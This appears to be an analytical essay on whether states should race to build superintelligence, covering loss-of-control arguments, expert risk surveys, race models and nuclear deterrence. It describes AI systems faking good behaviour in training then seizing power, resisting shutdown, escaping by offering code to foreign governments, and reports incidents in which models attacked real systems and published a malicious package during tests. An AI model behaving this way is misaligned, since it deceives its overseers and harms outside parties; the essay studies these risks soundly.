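Testing gives only limited assurance, because the leading models can often tell when they are in a test and sometimes behave differently as a result. A more capable system might do this deliberately. The researcher Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that the most straightforward way of building advanced AI would probably end in loss of control unless developers took specific countermeasures. As *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises her argument, a model could fake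 good behaviour during training to win people's trust, then seize power after they deployed it.

Systems with the wrong goals would be less dangerous if they could be contained. But money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so a system with nearly any ambitious aim has a reason to acquire them and to avoid being switched off. It could harm people without malice, as in Stephen Hawking's example of an engineer on a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without hating ants. People couldn't count on switching the system off, even if it had made no copies of itself, because it might persuade someone to leave it running. Rendall and colleagues mention a further possibility, suggested by the researcher Lukas Gloor, that is especially bad for racing states. An escaping system could send its source code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate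 the world, and a government that was losing the race might well accept.

People who expected this would want to shut the system down early, which would give the system a reason to act before they did. Rendall and colleagues call this a security dilemma between people and AI, in which each might strike first even if both would rather cooperate.

The qualities that make superintelligence worth racing for also make it harder to control. A nuclear weapon needs people to use it, but Katzke and Futerman point out that a superintelligence would owe much of its military value to its ability to act on its own, so a state that wanted a decisive advantage would probably build a system that pursued goals independently. A state could limit its AI's independence, but it would give up some of that advantage.

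### Aguirre's case that superintelligence would absorb power

*Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) goes further, arguing that people could not have any meaningful control over a superintelligence built with methods like today's. Aguirre, who later co-wrote Roussel and colleagues' model, defines meaningful control as the ability to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

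Part of his argument is that control is adversarial. People would be trying to restrain a system faster and better at strategy than they are, and whatever restrictions they started with would eventually fail. This assumes that the system will have goals its operators don't share, so the argument is only as strong as the reasons for expecting such goals.

His argument from speed applies even to a system with the right goals. He imagines a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the speed of a rapidly growing company, so that a year there feels like about a week. Even if the staff are entirely loyal, the company has moved on by the time the chief executive has read a report and replied, and most decisions have to be made without anyone at the top understanding them. A government with a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be in much the same position. It would not yet have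 lost control in the usual sense, because the system would not be acting against the government's intentions, but it would have little chance of noticing if that changed.

Aguirre adds that competition and the economic pressure to delegate work to AI would erode any safeguards. He concludes that AI will act less and less like a tool that gives its owners power, and will "more and more absorb power" itself. Winning the race would only "determine who introduces an uncontrollable power into the world". If he is right, winning would not give a state the decisive advantage that proponents of racing expect, because its AI would hold that advantage.

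One reply is that the slow chief executive could hire fast assistants. Developers already use AI models to monitor other AI models, and systems nearly as fast as a superintelligence might be able to supervise it. That would help only if the supervising systems were trustworthy, so people would still have to solve the alignment problem for them, though perhaps in an easier form. Aguirre grants that a controlled superintelligence may be possible in theory. It would require formally verified systems, meaning systems mathematically proven to meet a specification, and developers would have to extend the systems' abilities gradually and with extreme care. He thinks this would take a near-complete reversal of current practice. His argument is therefore a strong one against building superintelligence soon, but a weaker one against ever building it.

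### Grounds for optimism

Each step in the case for pessimism could fail. A system with the wrong goals may have only modest ones, such as finishing a short task, which taking over the world would do little to advance. Even an ambitious system would have no reason to attempt a takeover without a realistic chance of success, and it might achieve more of its goals by working with people than by fighting them.

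Rendall and colleagues doubt that a superintelligence would, as some writers hope, arrive at the values people would hold if they were impartial and fully rational. Philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings would converge on the same moral truths, and a system that recognised those truths might not act on them.

A better reason for optimism is that progress may be slow enough for people to learn from failures. If AI passed human abilities gradually, smaller accidents would probably come first, and governments and developers could respond to them. They could do so only if the early failures were visible, and experts disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned system before it was powerful enough to resist correction.

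The political scientist James Fearon questions how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to conceive of isn't necessarily improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. That is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses the danger, but it doesn't give a government an estimate of how likely the danger is. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence on power-seeking AI in 2023, found it hard to be extremely confident in either direction.

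According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly" because experts disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them. The first two are questions about technology, but governments can partly decide how the systems are deployed.

### What experts have estimated

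*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) reports on the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite. The survey covered 2,778 AI researchers who had recently published at one of six leading venues. To see how much the wording mattered, the survey team gave random groups of participants one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

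The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a newer survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public from May and June 2026. The experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive would die within five years. They made separate estimates for a world where AI in 2030 was still only a capable assistant and one where it matched or surpassed the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

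| Respondents | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment because people cannot control AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI-related mass death by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% | not given |
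| AI experts, 2026 | AI-related mass death by 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% | not given |

The 2023 answers are inconsistent. Researchers asked about loss of control gave higher probabilities than those asked about AI advances in general, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could destroy or disempower humanity, and so cannot be more likely than all of them together. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues acknowledge such effects, and mention a related study in which different ways of asking changed college graduates' estimates of AI risk by nearly six orders of magnitude.

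Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, which is normal for a large survey but leaves room for bias. Participants who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher risk estimates, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts know little of the core ideas in AI safety. Learning about the risk may make people worry more, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about it. The answers are also three years old. According to the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, which runs the survey, there was another round in 2024, but its results had not been released as of October 2025.

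The 2026 survey is more recent, but it measures the risk of catastrophe rather than loss of control. It would count a pandemic that terrorists engineered with AI's help, but not a bloodless takeover by AI. It is still relevant because the experts thought the danger five times greater under rapid progress, which a race is meant to bring about.

Roussel and colleagues set the risk from racing at 15%, which these surveys support only weakly. They acknowledge that median forecasts of extinction are often around 5%, but say that researchers consider wider catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of human control, much more likely. However, the questions behind that 5% already covered permanent disempowerment. Roussel and colleagues also note that between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of such outcomes, but the share of researchers who were worried does not yield a probability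 of 15%. They also cite an earlier finding of a 31% risk of "bad or extremely bad outcomes" from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). That survey dates from 2012 and 2013, and an outcome can be bad without anyone losing control of AI.

The means in the 2023 survey come closest to 15%, but a minority of very high estimates pulls them well above the medians. The researchers were also estimating the danger from AI however people develop it, and none of the questions concerned a race. The 15% figure is therefore reasonable only as an illustration.

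People who work on the problem directly sometimes give higher figures. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade at above 10%, according to that month's *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. He judged the risk from current models to be low. His estimate is one person's judgment, although he sees evidence that few outsiders do, and it covers a decade rather than a century.

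Nearly all these estimates are too high for a government to ignore but too low to make racing plainly suicidal, so whether to race depends on how bad it would be for the rival to win.

### What current systems have shown

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic at first regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept describing their surroundings as simulated.

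In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and revised that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Anthropic now thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards concluding that nothing was real, and that the models had pursued their task recklessly. It also regretted making strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Researchers then reran the model from various points in the record, editing the evidence it had seen up to each point. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was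 unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

The other models behaved somewhat better. An internal research model stopped its attack once it identified its target as real, though in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

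Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned task. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that additional alignment training reduced biased reasoning. But its tests before release had not detected misalignment this severe.

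These incidents support only part of the case for pessimism. They show that training can produce dangerous behaviour that nobody wanted and that developers can fail to find it in advance. But each model was pursuing, far too single-mindedly, a task that people had set, so the incidents don't show a system seeking power for its own ends. Newer models behaved better, which also counts against the idea that misbehaviour must grow with capability, although they took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that their surroundings were simulated.

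The companies' overall judgments remain fairly reassuring. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. A later Anthropic report judged that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR reviewed that claim in October 2026 and agreed with it as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

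METR's reason for agreeing matters more here than its agreement. If models are safe mainly because they can't yet do enough damage, that safety will disappear as they improve, and a race is an effort to improve them as fast as possible.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) is more encouraging. It reports that AI agents doing alignment research at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and that their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If this continues to work with larger models, safety research could speed up along with everything else. However, the agents had a clear score to improve, and nobody has a reliable score for the failure that matters most in a superintelligence, which is one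 that the system hides. People would also have to trust the agents that did the research.

Evidence from current systems is hard to extrapolate to far more capable ones. Bad behaviour today proves that current training methods can go wrong, but developers may fix them. Good behaviour is ambiguous, because a system with dangerous goals also has reason to behave well while it is too weak to achieve them. Rendall and colleagues fear that a run of apparent successes could make governments complacent, as they think the absence of nuclear war has done. The most informative evidence would come from systems that could cause a catastrophe but didn't, and gathering it would mean risking one.

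### When two governments disagree about the risk

Governments act on what they believe about the danger, so if the American and Chinese governments read the same evidence differently, the less worried one could lead both to build superintelligence. Suppose both consider domination by the other as bad as losing control, and each thinks there is a 5% chance that the other is secretly building despite an agreement. One government puts its own chance of losing control at 15%, so it keeps the agreement. The other puts it at 1%, so it breaks the agreement and builds. The worried government then discovers the project and concludes that its rival is almost certain to succeed. By the same reasoning, it should now build too, although it still puts the chance of catastrophe at 15%.

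Rendall and colleagues relate this to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several actors determines what happens to all of them. The problem gets worse as the number of actors grows, even if each is sensible. If two governments each have a one-in-five chance of wrongly concluding that superintelligence is safe enough to build, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 36%. With five governments, it is about 67%.

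Roussel and colleagues' model treats losing control as equally bad for both states, so it leaves out cases where they hold different beliefs about the danger. They expect that such differences would affect whether a moratorium is rational, as would each state's knowledge of what the other believes, but they leave the question to later work. Knowledge of the other's beliefs matters because a government convinced of the danger may still race if it thinks its rival is not.

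A state that fears losing control of AGI has a selfish interest in how likely its rival thinks that loss is. Governments usually hide the faults of their most powerful technology, but a country may be safer if its rival also has the evidence that AI is hard to control. The rival has reason to distrust such a warning, since it would fall behind if it slowed down and the warning proved false. It is more likely to accept evidence that its own scientists can check. As a small example, Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could build on the analysis.

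Competing companies have also begun to let the same outside organization examine them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the participation of all four. But all four are American, and a government would find it much harder to open a secret project to a foreign inspector.

Rendall and colleagues also recommend joint research on AI safety, which they think might succeed even if attempts to restrict AI fail. This research would make whichever country deployed superintelligence first more likely to know how to align it. However, while a warning gives a rival a reason to hold back by raising its estimate of the danger, a safety method that works can lower that estimate and give the rival a reason to build. If the method were less reliable than it seemed, sharing it could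 leave both countries worse off.

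## How haste makes loss of control more likely

A developer's chance of losing control of its AI depends partly on how much care it takes, and competition discourages care. Suppose a company finds something worrying in a new model and needs a month to investigate. Without a competitor, the investigation only delays the company by a month, but if a competitor is two weeks behind, the company may lose the race. Competition can therefore make AI more dangerous even if every developer understands the technology equally well and nobody wants an accident.

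### A model of corner-cutting

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) describes the problem with a simple model:

1. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
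4. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. If *e* is 0, it doesn't care which team succeeds. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, as the United States does in Katzke and Futerman's example.

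Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1, each knows the other's, and *e* is 1. If the leader took every precaution, a safety level of 1, its score would be only 0.5, and the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.6. The laggard would take that gamble, because losing is worth nothing to it. To be secure, the leader has to cut its own safety level to 0.4, where the laggard could do no better than draw level, even with no precautions. The leader then wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. If *e* were 0.5, the leader could stop at 0.8, with a 20% chance of disaster, because the laggard would no longer gain by taking the risks needed to win.

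In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The leader skimps on safety only because the laggard is close behind, even though the laggard never builds anything.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know less about each other. With μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
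|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes a disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking in deciding who wins. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

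In a 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing more about the teams' capability surprisingly makes the race more dangerous. Teams are most careful when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation at the time, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. When every team's capability is public, two closely matched teams cut corners on safety, no matter how capable they both are.

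*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) revises this result by adding luck. The state with the higher score always wins in the earlier model, but in this one a state that leads its rival by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. If *m* is very large, the results match the earlier model's. If *m* is close to 0, cutting corners barely raises a state's chance of winning, so both states take every precaution. Between these extremes, the danger generally grows with *m*.

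Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when *m* is high, above about 6 in the case they plot. At that value, a state that cuts its safety by 0.1 against an equal rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 65%. When *m* is lower, public knowledge is safer, because states that discover they are far apart in capabilities compete less, and this outweighs the extra danger between close rivals.

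They also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster, for example by testing an unfinished system. Both states then take even less care, because a state's caution sets back only that state but protects both. This version fits AI better, because a company could lose control of a model it had never released.

Proponents of the argument cite the first atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible, and the United States drastically increased its spending. It later went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller and some colleagues still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. This history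 fits the model, but the United States already had enough reason to hurry because it had entered the war in December 1941.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race is more decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one and when states expect rapid progress. Both conditions hold for AI in 2026, so an AI race may be among the more dangerous races they consider.

### Why safety research needs a developer that can stop

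In practice, a developer can't simply choose safety at the last moment, as it can in the two models, because researchers have to invent much of it first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a framework from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its most capable system stays below the level of capability it knows how to handle. Safety research raises that level. Risk evaluation, meaning tests and forecasts of what AI can do, shows the developer when it is about to exceed that level and so has to stop.

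A test showing that a model can deceive its monitors is useful mainly if the company will then hold the model back. If the company deploys it anyway, it can perhaps add some monitoring. Much of current safety research consists of such tests. Most researchers who develop techniques for using untrustworthy models safely expect them to work only up to some level of capability, so these techniques also depend on companies being willing to stop there.

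Racing also gives safety researchers less time with each generation of models. If AI improves twice as fast, a model that would have been the best available for six months is the best for only three. Researchers then have half as long to study it, and to use it as an assistant, before they face something more dangerous. A race could make up for this by bringing in twice as many safety researchers, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to draw both people and AI into making models more capable.

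Proponents of racing reply that safety research needs the most advanced models. Much of this is true. Researchers could not study how a model behaves when it detects signs of a test until models could detect them, and results from weak models may not apply to strong ones. OpenAI planned to build an AI that could do alignment research as well as a person, then use it to align more powerful systems. Anthropic's success in August with automated alignment researchers makes such plans more plausible.

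If advanced models are the best tools for safety research, a developer should build one and then use it for as long as possible before building the next. A race prevents this. OpenAI's record on safety research is also discouraging. It promised its alignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it broke the promise, and it disbanded the team in 2024.

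### How far ahead a careful leader must be

Aschenbrenner answers that the United States should be far enough ahead to have time for caution. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this. With public information, a larger lead lets the leading team take more precautions, and a lead of at least *e* lets it take all of them. Anyone who thinks somebody will build superintelligence regardless should prefer a leader who is a year ahead to one who is a week ahead.

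But how the leader gets its lead matters. Restricting China's supply of chips, as Amodei proposes, can widen the gap without making the leader less careful. A sprint widens it partly by giving up the precautions that the lead was supposed to allow time for. If the sprint makes the rival hurry too, the same gap in capability also gives the leader less time, since a rival that doubles its speed reaches the leader's current level in half as many months.

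The leader must also know how far ahead it is. If a government thinks China is between three and twelve months behind, it can count on only three months for safety work, even if its lead is actually twelve. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

Even a large and well-measured lead may not make the race safe, because the laggard also decides how much risk to take. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model in which a wider gap makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high.

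Katzke and Futerman doubt that the leader would be far enough ahead to slow down for safety. They argue that China would tolerate an American superintelligence project only if it thought it had a good chance of winning itself, which it would think only if the race were very close. Both states would then put almost all their effort into speed, leaving no margin for safety. A comfortable American lead would remove that problem but give China a stronger reason to attack.

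On this argument, a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in AI capability. AI would be hardest to control during such a jump, so that is when a pause would matter most. But the leading state would also be most reluctant to pause then, because each week of delay would give up the most ground to its rivals.

A state that pulled ahead gradually would have more time for safety work, but its rivals would also have more time to catch up or interfere. If they could do neither, Aschenbrenner's plan would look considerably better.

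### What AI companies did under competition in 2026

Competition among AI companies offers a partial test, although companies have less at stake than states. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original safety policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations alone.

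Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world might be less safe. It added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

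In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. It said it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. For instance, the highest standard of protection against theft by foreign governments is "currently not possible", according to a RAND report it quotes.

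The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The policy does not define a significant lead. If all its close competitors can make such a case for their own models, Anthropic will delay as needed to match them. Neither commitment applies if a less careful rival is close behind, although Anthropic has since added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

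This is much like the behaviour in the models. The leader is careful when it is well ahead or can trust its rivals to be careful, but it does not promise to be careful in a close race.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic no longer has to pass any fixed test before it releases a model. He reports in a companion piece that many outsiders think the company broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside Anthropic, answers that the policy always warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a fair defence against the charge of bad faith, but it also means the old promise was less firm than it sounded.

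In September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Anthropic pointed to its testing and scaling policy, and told City AM that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (*Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*). By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*). OpenAI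 replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

In November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people signed it within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The Center also objects that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, according to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026). The statement is right that Anthropic "weakened its safety pledges" but wrong that it did so "quietly", since Anthropic announced the change and explained it at length.

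The resignations and the statement are evidence of what informed people fear, but they don't show that any company has released a model it expected to cause a catastrophe. The policy change is stronger evidence, because the company that made it wanted to be careful and explained why competition stopped it from promising to be.

Some precautions have survived competition. Anthropic introduced stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025 and considered the burden reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety policies broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first one. Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes that every precaution slows a team down, so it overstates how much competition discourages safeguards that cause little delay. This objection does not apply to a long pause, which would slow a team considerably.

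A government could make all its companies slow down together, or merge them into one project. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging as a way to reduce the number of teams, but it helps much less if it also makes the contest more hostile. In their model, when everyone's capability is public, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a 45% chance of disaster. Two rival national projects that each considered the other's success as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1) would have a 42% chance.

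## Whether the winner would gain a lasting advantage

A government might accept the dangers of a hurried project if it expected a large enough advantage from winning. Proponents of racing say the advantage would be decisive, but it would also have to last long enough for the winner to use it.

### From the first AGI to dominance

On the usual account, AGI leads to dominance in four steps. First, it speeds up research, including research on AI. Faster research then leads to rapid economic growth, and the larger economy produces new weapons in large numbers. Finally, those weapons, or the AI itself, disable the rival's nuclear deterrent.

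The first step has the most evidence behind it, because METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI that does AI research. Rendall and colleagues add that more than half the participants in the 2023 survey of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

However, people are still essential to this research. Wu (2026), writing for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *研究显示美企AI模型能力加速提升*, reports that METR found AI could not yet make major contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though there were signs this might change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones.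 When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

Kapoor and his co-authors nevertheless call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. AI may find a promising drug in days, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They want to make trials faster, so they don't regard the delay as fixed. But if institutions take years to adapt, a state that reaches AGI six months early may have gained little by the time its rival catches up.

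Weapons face similar delays, as James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. An AGI might design a brilliant drone swarm, but someone would still have to build the factories, and an army would have to learn to use the drones. Each stage involves thousands of decisions by people who want different things.

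Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied the history of general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which find uses throughout an economy. They argued in 2023 that these technologies change military power slowly, as industries and armed forces adopt them, and favour countries with a strong industrial base in the technology, so the country that invents one may not gain the most. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who cite this work, add that slow progress in robotics will limit how quickly AI can increase military strength if that strength depends on having large numbers of weapons such as drones.

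The comparison with electricity may understate how quickly AI would take effect, because an AGI could do much of the planning, such as designing factories, that slowed earlier technologies. A superintelligence might also give a state an advantage without first transforming its economy, by attacking a rival's computers or manipulating the rival's leaders. So the case for a decisive advantage depends most on whether AI could disable a nuclear deterrent.

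### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts fear an AI might locate all of a state's missile submarines and mobile launchers by combining faint signals from many satellites and underwater sensors, and that others fear AI could design an impenetrable missile defence.

Fearon thinks both are unlikely. He starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that a state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. Even enormous economic growth from AGI would therefore not enable a state to conquer a nuclear rival. The state would have to destroy nearly all the rival's weapons or stop them from reaching their targets.

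A disarming strike has to succeed against every submarine, launcher, bomber and hidden store at about the same time. Suppose a state has 100 weapons, each able to destroy a city, and an attacker has a 99% chance of eliminating each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only a 37% chance of eliminating them all. Even if the chance for each weapon is 99.9%, the attacker has about a one-in-ten chance of losing at least one city. Its leaders would also have to trust these figures without having tested the attack. Fearon doubts that even an AGI could reliably estimate the odds, because so many steps would be uncertain.

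The defender can make a first strike harder by adding decoys, keeping more bombers in the air, or hiding weapons on the seabed. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States could put them in Lake Superior, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters. Edward Geist, whose book on AI and nuclear war Fearon cites, argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine the sensor data needed for a successful first strike.

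A cyberattack might avoid having to strike weapons one by one, since a single flaw in a command system could disable many missiles together. Fearon replies that nuclear states already keep these systems largely disconnected from outside networks, and could separate them more strictly and use codes printed on paper. Any loss of communications would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered.

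A perfect missile defence looks even harder. Missiles can change course unpredictably or travel among decoys, and a state can deliver a nuclear weapon without a missile, for example by smuggling it in. Smugglers bring large quantities of drugs into well-guarded countries, and in 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

Fearon concedes that none of this would help if AI could control the minds of a country's leaders, a possibility he considers fanciful. Others think people are poor judges of what a superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people speculating about whether it could disarm a deterrent might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon answers that nobody can plan for an AI that might do anything physics allows. He adds that racing for such powers would then make little sense, because no safeguard could be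 strong enough for people to trust even their own government with them.

Fearon's case is more vulnerable on timing. He himself says that how quickly a state can strengthen its deterrent depends on its politics and organisations, which might take years to respond to an AI that improved in months. An attacker that needed new sensors or interceptors would also face delays. The greatest danger is therefore a sudden attack that needs only software, and a state can take countermeasures against that, such as disconnecting command systems, before AGI arrives.

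### Reaching a threshold or keeping a long lead

Even if AI could defeat a deterrent, the first state to build AGI might not be the one to benefit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish between an advantage that comes from reaching a certain level of capability and one that requires a long lead.

Proponents of racing seem to assume that AI at some level of capability, say level 20, would let its owner dominate anyone at level 19 or below. Level 20 might, for example, be the first at which AI can find every submarine. Reaching it even a week before a rival would then matter a great deal. But the winner would have to use its advantage within that week, before its rival reached the same level or moved its submarines.

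Each level of AI capability may instead help only a little. A state at level 20 could not dominate one at level 19, because the rival's AI would find most of the same weaknesses and help repair them. To dominate its rival, a state might need to be at level 30 while the rival was at 15. Winning the race to AGI by a few months would then not let a state dominate its rival unless the gap kept growing.

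Recursive self-improvement could make a lead grow. If AI progress became ten times faster and a rival stayed eight months behind, the gap would equal 80 months of progress at the old rate, or nearly seven years. This is the best argument that a short lead could become decisive. But the rival might not stay eight months behind. Miles Brundage and Grace Werner argue that catching up is easier than moving ahead because additional computing power and data bring diminishing returns. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite this argument but accept that AI might escape the limit by finding ever more efficient training methods. Nobody knows how soon those gains would also diminish.

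### How a lead leaks away

A rival can also catch up by stealing. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model without the cost of training it. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND defined five levels of security for weights, according to the attackers that each should withstand:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets.
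3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. Ordinary operations by the most capable states.
5. Those states' top-priority operations.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at security level 2 or 3, and that no fix would bring them to level 4 or 5 within a few months. When Anthropic revised its safety policy, it quoted RAND in calling level 5 unattainable for now. China would surely give top priority to stealing a model expected to bring world domination.

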